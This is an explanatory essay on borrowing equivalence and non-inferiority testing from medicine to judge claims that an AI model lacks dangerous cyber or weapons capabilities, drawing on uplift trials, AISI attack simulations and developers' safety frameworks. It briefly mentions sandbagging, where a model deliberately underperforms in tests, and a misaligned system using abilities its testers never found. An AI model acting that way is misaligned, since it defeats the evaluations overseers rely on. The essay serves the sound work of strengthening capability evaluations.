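# Showing that an AI capability is absent: equivalence and non-inferiority margins borrowed from medicine

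## Why failing to find a capability does not show it is absent

Equivalence testing is a branch of statistics for showing that a difference is too small to matter. Statisticians in drug development and regulation worked out most of it from the 1970s onward, because ordinary significance tests could not answer some of their questions. The maker of a generic tablet has to show that the tablet delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original does. A company with a new medicine that is easier to take may want to show that it works nearly as well as the old one. In both cases the investigators choose a margin, the largest difference they would still treat as negligible, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

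Developers of AI systems now make similar claims. Before releasing a model, many of them test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the testers see little sign of the ability, the developer may announce that the model does not have it. This is an absence claim, a statement that a model's capability lies below a named level. The testers have observed only that the capability did not show up in the tests they ran, which is a weaker statement. Medical statisticians have studied the difference between these two statements for decades, and a small invented trial shows how large it can be.

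### A trial with no significant difference

Suppose researchers recruit 80 people without specialist training and set them a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. They randomly assign 40 people to work with ordinary internet access and the other 40 to work with the same access and an AI model. Two people complete the task without the model (5%), and four complete it with the model (10%). Evaluators call the improvement people get from an AI system "uplift". Here the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of two.

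The usual analysis is a superiority test. It starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the AI makes no difference, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to calculate this for small counts. Six of the 80 people succeeded. If the AI made no difference, the same six would have succeeded in either group, and only the random assignment decided how they split. They would split three and three about 32% of the time, and at least as unevenly as the observed two and four the other 68%, so the p-value is about 0.68. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

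A superiority test cannot show that a model gives no uplift, whatever the results. The test starts by assuming no difference and can only provide evidence against that assumption, so a non-significant result leaves the assumption unproven.

A non-significant result can be a type II error, which means missing a real difference. The 0.05 convention caps the probability of a type I error, declaring a difference where none exists, at 5%, but the probability of a type II error can be high unless the researchers recruit enough people. A test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and in the invented trial the power is low. Because two of the unaided people succeeded, Fisher's test would have reached significance only if at least nine of the AI-aided people had succeeded. If the AI truly doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would return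 a significant result about 4% of the time. Even if the AI raised the rate from 5% to 25%, the researchers would miss the difference in roughly one trial out of three.

A confidence interval is the range of true effects that remain compatible with the data, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from trial to trial, is the square root of (0.05 × 0.95 / 40) + (0.10 × 0.90 / 40), or about 5.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 5 points gives an interval from about −6.5 to +16.5. The data are therefore compatible with the AI having hindered people slightly, and also with it having added 16 points to a baseline of 5%. (This normal approximation is crude when the counts are as low as two and four, but a score-based interval,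 which handles small counts better, is also wide, from about −8 to +18.5.) The top of the interval is the upper confidence bound, the largest true effect still compatible with the data at the stated confidence. It matters more than the p-value to anyone worried about a dangerous capability.

Medical researchers have often mistaken a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling non-significant trials "negative". Their main example was a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with a procedure, sclerotherapy, in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of detecting it. They still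 concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

People can die when a non-significant result is taken to show that a beneficial treatment does not work. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five reached significance. Pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality, but the lack of significance in most of them had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. Moher (1994) examined 102 reports of randomised trials with negative results and found that only 20 commented on whether the observed differences mattered clinically. A decade later, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) pointed out the same mistake in a BMJ paper, which had concluded that removing children's adenoids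 was not effective although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in the risk of further ear infections.

It does limited harm to assume that a new treatment has no effect until someone shows one, because doctors go on using what they already have. Altman and Bland pointed out that this assumption is dangerous when the question is about a hazard. They gave the examples of pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy from cows, and asked whether anyone could be comfortable that a lack of clear evidence meant a negligible risk. The same concern applies to dangerous AI capabilities.

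### Reversing the null hypothesis

The remedy is to start from the null hypothesis that the true uplift is at least as large as the margin. If the data allow researchers to reject it, they have positive evidence that the uplift is smaller than the margin.

*Trials to assess equivalence* (Jones, Jarvis and colleagues, 1996) explains that reversing the hypotheses also swaps the two types of error. The type I error, whose probability researchers cap in advance, becomes declaring an effect negligible when it is not. The type II error becomes failing to show that a negligible effect is negligible. This suits safety claims because it limits the probability of the more dangerous mistake. Having fewer participants makes a reassuring "no significant difference" easier to get in a superiority test, but in the reversed test it widens the confidence interval, making it harder for a sponsor to show that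 the effect lies within the margin.

The one-sided version is the non-inferiority test, named for drug trials in which investigators show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. For an AI capability the direction is reversed, and researchers have to show that people with the AI do not outperform people without it by more than the margin. This is close to showing "non-inferior safety", which the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (released for consultation in November 2025) lists among the aims of such comparisons. Non-inferior safety means that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment, and in an AI trial uplift takes the place of the adverse reaction.

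The null hypothesis is that uplift is at least the margin, Δ, and the alternative is that it is less than Δ. The researchers subtract Δ from the observed uplift, divide by the standard error, and reject the null hypothesis at the 2.5% level if the result is below −1.96. This is the same as checking whether the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below Δ.

With a margin of 20 points, the observed uplift of 5 points is 15 points below the margin. That is about 2.6 standard errors (15 divided by 5.9), which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.005, so the researchers can reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the AI adds less than 20 points. With a margin of 5 points, the observed uplift equals the margin, so the test statistic is zero and p is 0.5. Recruiting more people would not have helped if the rates had stayed at 5% and 10%, because the test statistic would still be zero.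 Data from the same 80 people therefore support an absence claim at a 20-point margin but not at a 5-point margin.

The trial's failure to rule out uplift of 5 points or more does not show that uplift is that large. The result is inconclusive, as are the results of many studies labeled "no effect". Conversely, a statistically significant difference can still be small enough to support a claim of absence. If 5,000 people in each group had succeeded at rates of 5% and 6%, the difference would be significant, with p near 0.03. Yet the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.9 points, which would support the absence claim at a 5-point margin.

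An equivalence test is the two-sided version, used to show that a difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). One test is of the hypothesis that the difference is −Δ or lower, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher. Investigators declare equivalence only if they reject both hypotheses, so each test can run at the full level α with no correction for testing twice. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether a confidence interval of level 1 − 2α lies wholly between −Δ and +Δ, so tests at 5% go with a 90% interval and tests at 2.5% with a 95% interval.

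Applied to the invented trial, with the normal approximation throughout, the one-sided tests come out as follows.

| Margin | p-value against "uplift is at least +Δ" | p-value against "uplift is −Δ or lower" | Non-inferiority at 2.5% | Equivalence at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.044 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 20 points | 0.005 | below 0.001 | Shown | Shown |

For a dangerous capability, the second column of p-values is mostly irrelevant. Few people would object if a model made a would-be attacker less competent, so a one-sided test is usually the right one for showing that the capability is absent.

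Jones and colleagues work through a trial designed to show that two asthma inhalers are equivalent. The investigators would treat the inhalers as equivalent if the average difference in patients' morning peak airflow was within 15 litres per minute in either direction. Before the trial, they calculated that they needed 150 patients in each group. The group averages were 420 and 417 litres per minute. The difference had a standard error of 4, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.8 to 10.8, well within the 15-litre margin.

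This arithmetic doesn't determine what the margin should be. The invented trial passes with a margin of 20 points, but a model that raises people's chance of success from 5% to 24% makes them almost five times as likely to succeed, which might alarm a safety official. Schuirmann leaves the choice of limits to experts in biopharmaceutics and medicine, adding "not by the statistician!" If nobody has justified the margin, a result tested against it is of very little use, however small the p-value.

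### Where the method came from

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, trace the test of equivalence against a fixed margin to a section of Erich Lehmann's 1959 textbook. The test came into practical use with generic drugs. To be approved in the United States and Europe, most generics must be shown to be bioequivalent, which means roughly that the copy delivers the active ingredient as the original does. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, describe this as a problem where people want to infer practical equivalence instead of the usual significant difference.

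W. J. Westlake proposed an approach based on confidence intervals in 1976. Koobs and Koning read him as proposing, in effect, that researchers report how large the difference might still be, without setting a threshold beforehand. His intervals were symmetric about zero, and Kirkwood (1981), in *Bioequivalence Testing*, called the premise behind them "highly questionable". Dunnett and Gent in 1977, and Blackwelder in 1982, put the problem in the framework of Lehmann's textbook, where the null hypothesis was that the difference was at least as large as a margin the investigators had set beforehand. Schuirmann introduced the two one-sided tests in 1981.

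Schuirmann's 1987 paper argues against a method that an AI evaluator could easily reinvent, which he calls the power approach. Investigators test for a difference in the ordinary way, find none, and declare equivalence because the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference that mattered. Schuirmann shows that this method can accept a noisy study and reject a more precise one. In his example, the equivalence limits are ±20 units and the study is small, with 10 degrees of freedom (as in a two-treatment crossover study with 12 subjects). If the observed difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, the power approach declares the products equivalent. If the standard error is 2, it does not, because the more precise data make the same 10-unit difference statistically significant. The two one-sided tests correctly declare equivalence in the precise study and not in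 the noisy one.

The power approach also fails to control the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. Schuirmann writes that many of its users believed this risk was 5%. The actual maximum was about 6% in his small study and nearly 10% in a larger one, and it climbs towards 20% as studies grow. He also criticised a rival procedure from Hauck and Anderson, which could declare equivalence when the two one-sided p-values were 0.44 and 0.40, meaning the data could not rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," he wrote, and such a study should have no chance of establishing equivalence.

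Reversing the null hypothesis does not solve every problem, as Senn (1993) warned early on in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*. If a trial could not have detected a difference, its two groups will look alike whether or not the treatments differ, and they will pass the reversed test as equivalent. Trialists call the ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity. In a superiority trial, a lack of it makes the investigator less likely to show a real effect, whereas in an equivalence trial, as the European Medicines Agency notes, it raises the chance of a false claim of equivalence.

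The agency's draft keeps the fixed margin as its standard, but Koobs and Koning think the field went wrong after Westlake. They argue that margins can rarely be justified objectively, so investigators should report the upper bound and let others decide whether it is low enough. For the invented trial, that means publishing "below 14.6 points, with 95% confidence" (the one-sided bound) without a verdict. This helps readers who have not settled on a margin. It helps less when a developer has already promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a named level, because the decision then depends on a single number. Koobs and Koning allow for that case, since they consider a test at a fixed margin appropriate when the decision maker's loss depends only on which side of the margin the true effect lies. Reporting the bound alongside the test takes no extra work and serves both kinds of reader.

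### From drug trials to dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. These evaluations include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand and try to make it behave harmfully. They also include uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model, as in the invented trial. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a model has reached a hazard threshold, a capability level at which they judge that serious harm becomes possible or stronger safeguards are necessary. If a model falls below the threshold, its developer can release it under lighter precautions.

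In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, observes that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify calling their models safe. This reasoning is appealing because a model that cannot pass a biology quiz seems unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. It is also easy to apply, and while models were weak it was probably right more often than not. But it works only while scores stay low. The same article reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory protocols within months of the benchmark's release, compared with about 79% for human experts.

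Even while scores are low, the reasoning slides from "did not" to "cannot", and it does so in two places.

One reason is that a small number of failed attempts cannot rule out a low success rate. Many evaluations have no human comparison group, and testers simply let the model attempt a task a number of times and count the successes. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will still fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, so twenty failures do not exclude a 10% success rate at the usual 5% level. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at or above a safety threshold. Non-inferiority drug trials reverse the usual null hypothesis in the same way, but they compare two groups instead of testing one.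 Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little power at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims.

The other gap, which has no close counterpart in a drug trial, is that a model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and effort that testers use to bring out the most it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from an earlier generation of models. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% on a single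 attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If the original testers had run their version ten thousand times, they could have put a very narrow interval around 5% that was correct for their setup but far below what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the best the model can do. This objection looks decisive against a claim about everything a model could ever do with any future tools, and no choice of margin answers it. But their treatment of misuse leaves room for a narrower claim. When the concern is a human attacker, they say evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit from the model, and a negative result can count as some evidence if the evaluators are better at this than the attackers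 would be. They doubt that current evaluations meet that condition, and they think the problem is much worse for a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities its testers never found. A claim that a model lacks a capability for misuse can at least specify the people, tools and amount of effort it covers, so there is a definite claim to test against a margin.

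## Writing down the absence claim before testing

The claim "The model cannot break into a company's network" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how often the model would have to succeed, what tools it has or how long it may keep trying. A developer who settles these details after seeing the results can choose whichever ones keep the claim true. Before testing, the developer needs to state in one sentence the quantity the testers will measure, what they will compare it with, the test conditions, the hazard threshold, the margin and the confidence level.

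A good example is "The Last Ones", a simulation built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its 32 steps run from scouting a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

### The parts of the claim

Testers could measure how often a model completes the whole attack or how many steps it completes on average, and the two measures can give very different impressions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished the attack. This gives some support to the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack alone, but much less to the claim that it would be useless to a human attacker, who could take over where it got stuck.

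If the worry is that a model will help human attackers, the developer has to choose whether to measure that help, called uplift, as a difference or a ratio. If a model raises people's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is 0.9 percentage points and the ratio is ten. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that each one succeeds and the harm each success does. With 1,000 attempts a year, this model adds nine successful attacks. It would add the same nine if it raised the chance from 50% to 50.9%, so the difference is the better guide to how much harm a model adds. A claim about success rates alone is still incomplete, because a model can also increase harm by encouraging more people to try.

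Comparing average scores, such as experts' marks on a written laboratory protocol, usually takes fewer participants than comparing pass rates, because a mark gives more information than a pass or fail. But someone then has to decide how large a difference in average marks counts as dangerous.

Testers can also measure the length of task a model can manage, in terms of the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test suite. An absence claim could take the same form. The measure is less useful for showing that the strongest models lack a capability. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every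 time on the suite's longest tasks, of which only six take an expert eight hours or more. AISI therefore has only a very loose upper limit for these models, but an absence claim needs a tight one.

The comparator matters most for claims about uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with those tools, 15% with last year's AI model and 18% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 13 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only 3 points over last year's model, so a developer could truthfully report a small uplift by choosing the more recent comparator. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have no comparator because they describe what the model itself can do. For such claims, testers compare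 the model's success rate with a fixed level.

The conditions include testers' access to the model, their elicitation effort and the token budget. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best scaffolding available, and to include fine-tuning if it plans to release the model's weights. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Ten failures at the lower budget therefore do little to support a claim of absence at the higher one.

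The test environment and the exact version of the model are conditions too. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so they are easier targets than most real companies. This makes a success hard to interpret, but a failure is more informative, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. Even so, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Mythos Preview at first could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If someone had claimed after the first test that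 Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the claim would have been false for the later checkpoint, which has the same name.

The hazard threshold connects the test to the harm. For The Last Ones, a developer might judge that serious harm becomes possible once a model completes the attack in half of its attempts. The margin would then be somewhere below 50%. How far below is a separate decision, and 30% will do for the arithmetic here. With these invented levels, the claim could read:

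> "Given 100 million tokens per attempt and the best scaffolding we could build, this checkpoint completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones in fewer than 30% of attempts, with 95% confidence. We put the hazard threshold at 50%."

A critic can now object to a particular part of the claim, for example by arguing that a criminal group would spend more than 100 million tokens or that 50% is too high.

### Who has to prove what

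The developer also has to say in advance what happens if the test is inconclusive. Under a presence rule, it adds safeguards only if testers show that the model has the capability, while under an absence rule, it adds them unless testers show that the upper confidence bound is below the margin. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong in either direction. When the evidence is weak, a presence rule lets the developer release the model with lighter safeguards, and the public bears the risk that the tests missed something. An absence rule instead requires the developer to add safeguards or pay for more tests.

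Small samples make a reassuring result easier to get under a presence rule, as they do in a superiority test. A model that completes the attack in 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, and about a 59% chance of failing all five in a shorter one. Under an absence rule with a 30% margin, a developer can't pass with fewer than nine attempts, even if the model fails them all.

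Anterola and colleagues propose a presence rule as a common minimum for all AI companies. A model would trigger stronger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on its rate of completing The Last Ones is above zero. Testers would have to fix the software setup, the budget (100 million tokens) and the number of attempts before testing. They would calculate the bound with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities for small counts instead of the normal approximation.

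The authors chose a lower bound to prevent the result from depending on "a single noisy draw", but it does not do this. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero when there are no successes and above zero when there is at least one. A single completion in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.5%, which triggers the rule, and the company would have to add safeguards.

One completion is still a sensible place for a trigger. No model from before 2026 had ever finished the attack, and Anterola and colleagues argue that a line between zero and non-zero is harder to dispute than one at 5%, for example. A genuine completion also proves that the model can do it at least some of the time. The rule is weaker when a model has no completions. A model that succeeds in one of every five attempts on average would still fail ten in a row about 11% of the time, and would then escape stronger safeguards.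 Anterola and colleagues accept that a model could fail every time at 100 million tokens and succeed with a larger budget. They present the rule as a minimum for setting and auditing thresholds, and leave decisions about release to a fuller assessment of the risk.

An absence rule isn't automatically stricter. If a model completes a task once in ten attempts, the upper bound on its completion rate is about 39%. It would pass an absence rule with a 40% margin, but Anterola and colleagues would require safeguards for it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer protects the public only when the margin is small enough that ruling out higher completion rates is useful.

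### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI's results illustrate the two rules on real data, although published counts for GPT-5.5 differ. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first announced that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues use the same count. In its later post on the pace of progress, AISI gave 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The counts for Mythos Preview differ because they come from two checkpoints. The original completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10.

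With no completions in ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%, because a model with a true rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. With two completions, the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds are about 4% and 51%. The test shows that the capability is absent if the upper bound is below the margin, and present if the lower bound is above it. If the margin lies between the bounds, the result is undetermined.

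| Completions in ten attempts | Lower bound | Upper bound | Does the lower bound exceed zero? | Verdict at a 30% margin | Verdict at a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0% | 26% | No | Shown absent | Undetermined |
| 2 (GPT-5.5, first count) | 4% | 51% | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 3 (GPT-5.5, later count; Mythos Preview, original checkpoint) | 9% | 61% | Yes | Undetermined | Shown present |
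| 6 (Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint) | 30.4% | 85% | Yes | Shown present | Shown present |

"Shown present" means only that the success rate is above the margin, so the capability is no longer negligible. Even with six completions, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's lower bound is well below the invented 50% hazard threshold. The discrepancy over GPT-5.5 doesn't affect the verdict at a 30% margin, but at 5% one extra completion changes it from undetermined to shown present.

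The rule that Anterola and colleagues propose requires nothing for Claude Opus 4.6. The model also passes an absence rule with a 30% margin, but not one with a 5% margin, because showing that a success rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row and the model has only ten. This is easy to miss in the paper's results table, which lists the success rates of three models that never completed the attack as "<0.05". The data support only "below 26%" for the two models with ten attempts each, and "below 18%" for the third, Claude Opus 4.5, which failed fifteen times.

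Even those figures may be too generous for two of the models, because their runs had different token budgets. AISI's post on Mythos Preview reports fifteen runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at up to 10 million tokens, but five each at up to 100 million. If the claim is about the larger budget, only those five runs count for each model, and five failures give an upper bound of 45% on the success rate. At a 30% margin, the verdict for both models would then change from shown absent to undetermined.

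Someone who chose the confidence level after seeing these results could also change the verdict. If the developer required 97.5% confidence on each side, which corresponds to the usual 95% interval, the upper bound for ten failures would rise to 31%. That is above a 30% margin, so the result for Claude Opus 4.6 would become undetermined. The lower bound for six completions would fall to about 26%, so the result for the newer Mythos Preview would become undetermined too.

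### How developers word the claim

When AI companies are unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability, they often say that they cannot rule it out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Its policy required those safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models and said that it could no longer do so, though it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had the capability. In the terms used above, the verdict was undetermined and Anthropic applied an absence rule.

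In August 2026, OpenAI used similar words in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

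OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a set of 20 newer ones, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The verdict had moved from undetermined to shown present in less than four weeks, although OpenAI gave no numerical cut-off in either announcement.

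It is easier to show that a model has reached a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level than to show that it has not. A model can reach the Critical level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened systems without human help. A few striking demonstrations can persuade experts that a model does this. To show that it doesn't, testers would have to say how many systems count as "many", choose a sample of hardened systems and state the highest success rate at which they would still call the capability absent.

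OpenAI's documents differ on where they place the burden of proof. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. If a model scores below them, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. This is closer to a presence rule, and the framework does not require an upper confidence bound below the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This follows an absence rule, but OpenAI describes it as something it has done out of caution and does not commit to doing it every time. The document also refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving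 their size.

Both documents, like Barnett and Thiergart, treat what testers elicit from a model as a lower bound on what it can do, so an absence claim also needs an argument about how much more an attacker could elicit. OpenAI comes closest to giving such an argument in its plans for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. One option in those plans is to use a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored without sandbagging.

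Most of the thresholds contain no number. The table gives shortened wording for the main ones whose text is public.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction (policy before 2026) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Nothing specific | None |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | None |
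| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack, unaided | Nothing specific | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models much faster | Pace of progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (September 2025) | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI | None |

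OpenAI's self-improvement threshold can be reached in two ways, only one of which includes a number. Raters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one quantitative threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy, also for AI that speeds up AI research, but noted that the company had not said how it would measure the speed-up. They scored the policy 25% on how far it defined its thresholds in numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly found that companies' cybersecurity thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities.

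In OpenAI's governance framework, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while in its Preparedness Framework it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To use either definition in a test, the company would have to convert it into a capability level, such as a success rate on a simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues attempt this for cyberattacks, but they chose many of the inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative.

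Some of these wordings have changed or may soon change. Anthropic's change log lists version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 29 April 2026. In the rewritten policy, the company gives capability thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. The rewrite also removed cyber operations as a category, according to Anterola and colleagues, after the previous version had left the threshold undecided. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it still applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

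People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal OpenAI made later that month that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. A developer that wanted to postpone those safeguards would still have to show that its model was below the next threshold. OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to measure, but a developer would need evidence linking a given value to a particular dangerous ability before using it in an absence claim.

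## How drug regulators set and justify a margin

The 30% margin in the claim about The Last Ones was invented, and a developer making a real claim would need to justify its margin. Drug regulators have asked companies for such justification for decades, and they accept two kinds. A statistical justification limits how much of an established drug's proven benefit over placebo a new drug may lose. A clinical justification is based on how much worse a result patients could reasonably accept.

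### Starting from what the old drug achieves

Companies usually run non-inferiority trials because it would be wrong to give patients a placebo. If one drug already prevents deaths after a heart attack, doctors cannot withhold it from half the patients in a trial of another, so they compare the new drug with the old one. The regulator still wants to know whether the new drug works better than a placebo. Because the trial has no placebo group, investigators have to estimate this indirectly, using earlier trials that compared the old drug with placebo.

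In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines M1 as the old drug's entire effect over placebo. If the new drug falls short of the old one by less than M1, it must have some effect of its own. But a drug that kept only a small part of a life-saving effect would be a poor replacement, so investigators normally test against a smaller margin, M2, which FDA defines as the largest clinically acceptable loss. M2 can never be larger than M1, because ruling out a loss bigger than M1 would not show that the new drug has any effect, even if doctors thought such a loss unimportant.

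The European Medicines Agency (EMA) illustrates the calculation with invented numbers in its draft guideline. Earlier trials found that the old drug beat placebo by 13 points on some scale of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The true advantage could be as small as 10, so EMA takes 10 as the largest margin anyone could use, which corresponds to M1. The investigators then decide that the new drug must keep at least 60% of the benefit. Sixty percent of 10 is 6, which leaves a margin of 4. Starting from the margin instead, the fraction preserved is

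(10 − 4) / 10 = 60%.

If the old drug's true advantage is 13 points, a loss of 4 would leave about 69% of it. The 60% figure is a minimum because it was calculated from a pessimistic estimate of that advantage.

In the new trial, the new drug does 5 points better than the old one, with an interval from 1 point worse to 11 points better. The largest loss compatible with the data is 1 point, which is inside the margin of 4, so the new drug passes. If the interval had reached down to 7 points worse, the drug would have failed at a margin of 4, but the trial would still have ruled out a loss of 10 points and so shown that the drug beats placebo.

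The preserved fraction also protects against a risk that the confidence interval doesn't cover. The calculation relies on the constancy assumption, that the old drug works as well now as it did in the earlier trials. If ordinary care has improved so much that the old drug now adds only 5 points, a new drug could pass with a margin of 10 even if it were 4 points worse than placebo. With a margin of 4, a drug at the edge of passing would be 4 points worse than the old drug and still 1 point better than placebo. EMA therefore normally expects the preserved fraction to be clearly above zero, and wants a stricter margin where investigators already know that conditions have changed.

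FDA's review of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, followed the same steps with real data. Pooled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, became M1. Officials decided that a replacement should keep at least half the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The company's trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and FDA approved the drug.

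That margin went out of date because deaths among placebo patients in the streptokinase trials had been falling over time, and a drug that prevents a constant share of deaths saves fewer lives as deaths become rarer. FDA gives the example of a treatment that always cuts the failure rate by a quarter. It lowers an 80% failure rate by 20 points but a 20% failure rate by only 5. A 20-point margin based on patients with the higher rate would be four times the drug's whole effect in patients with the lower rate.

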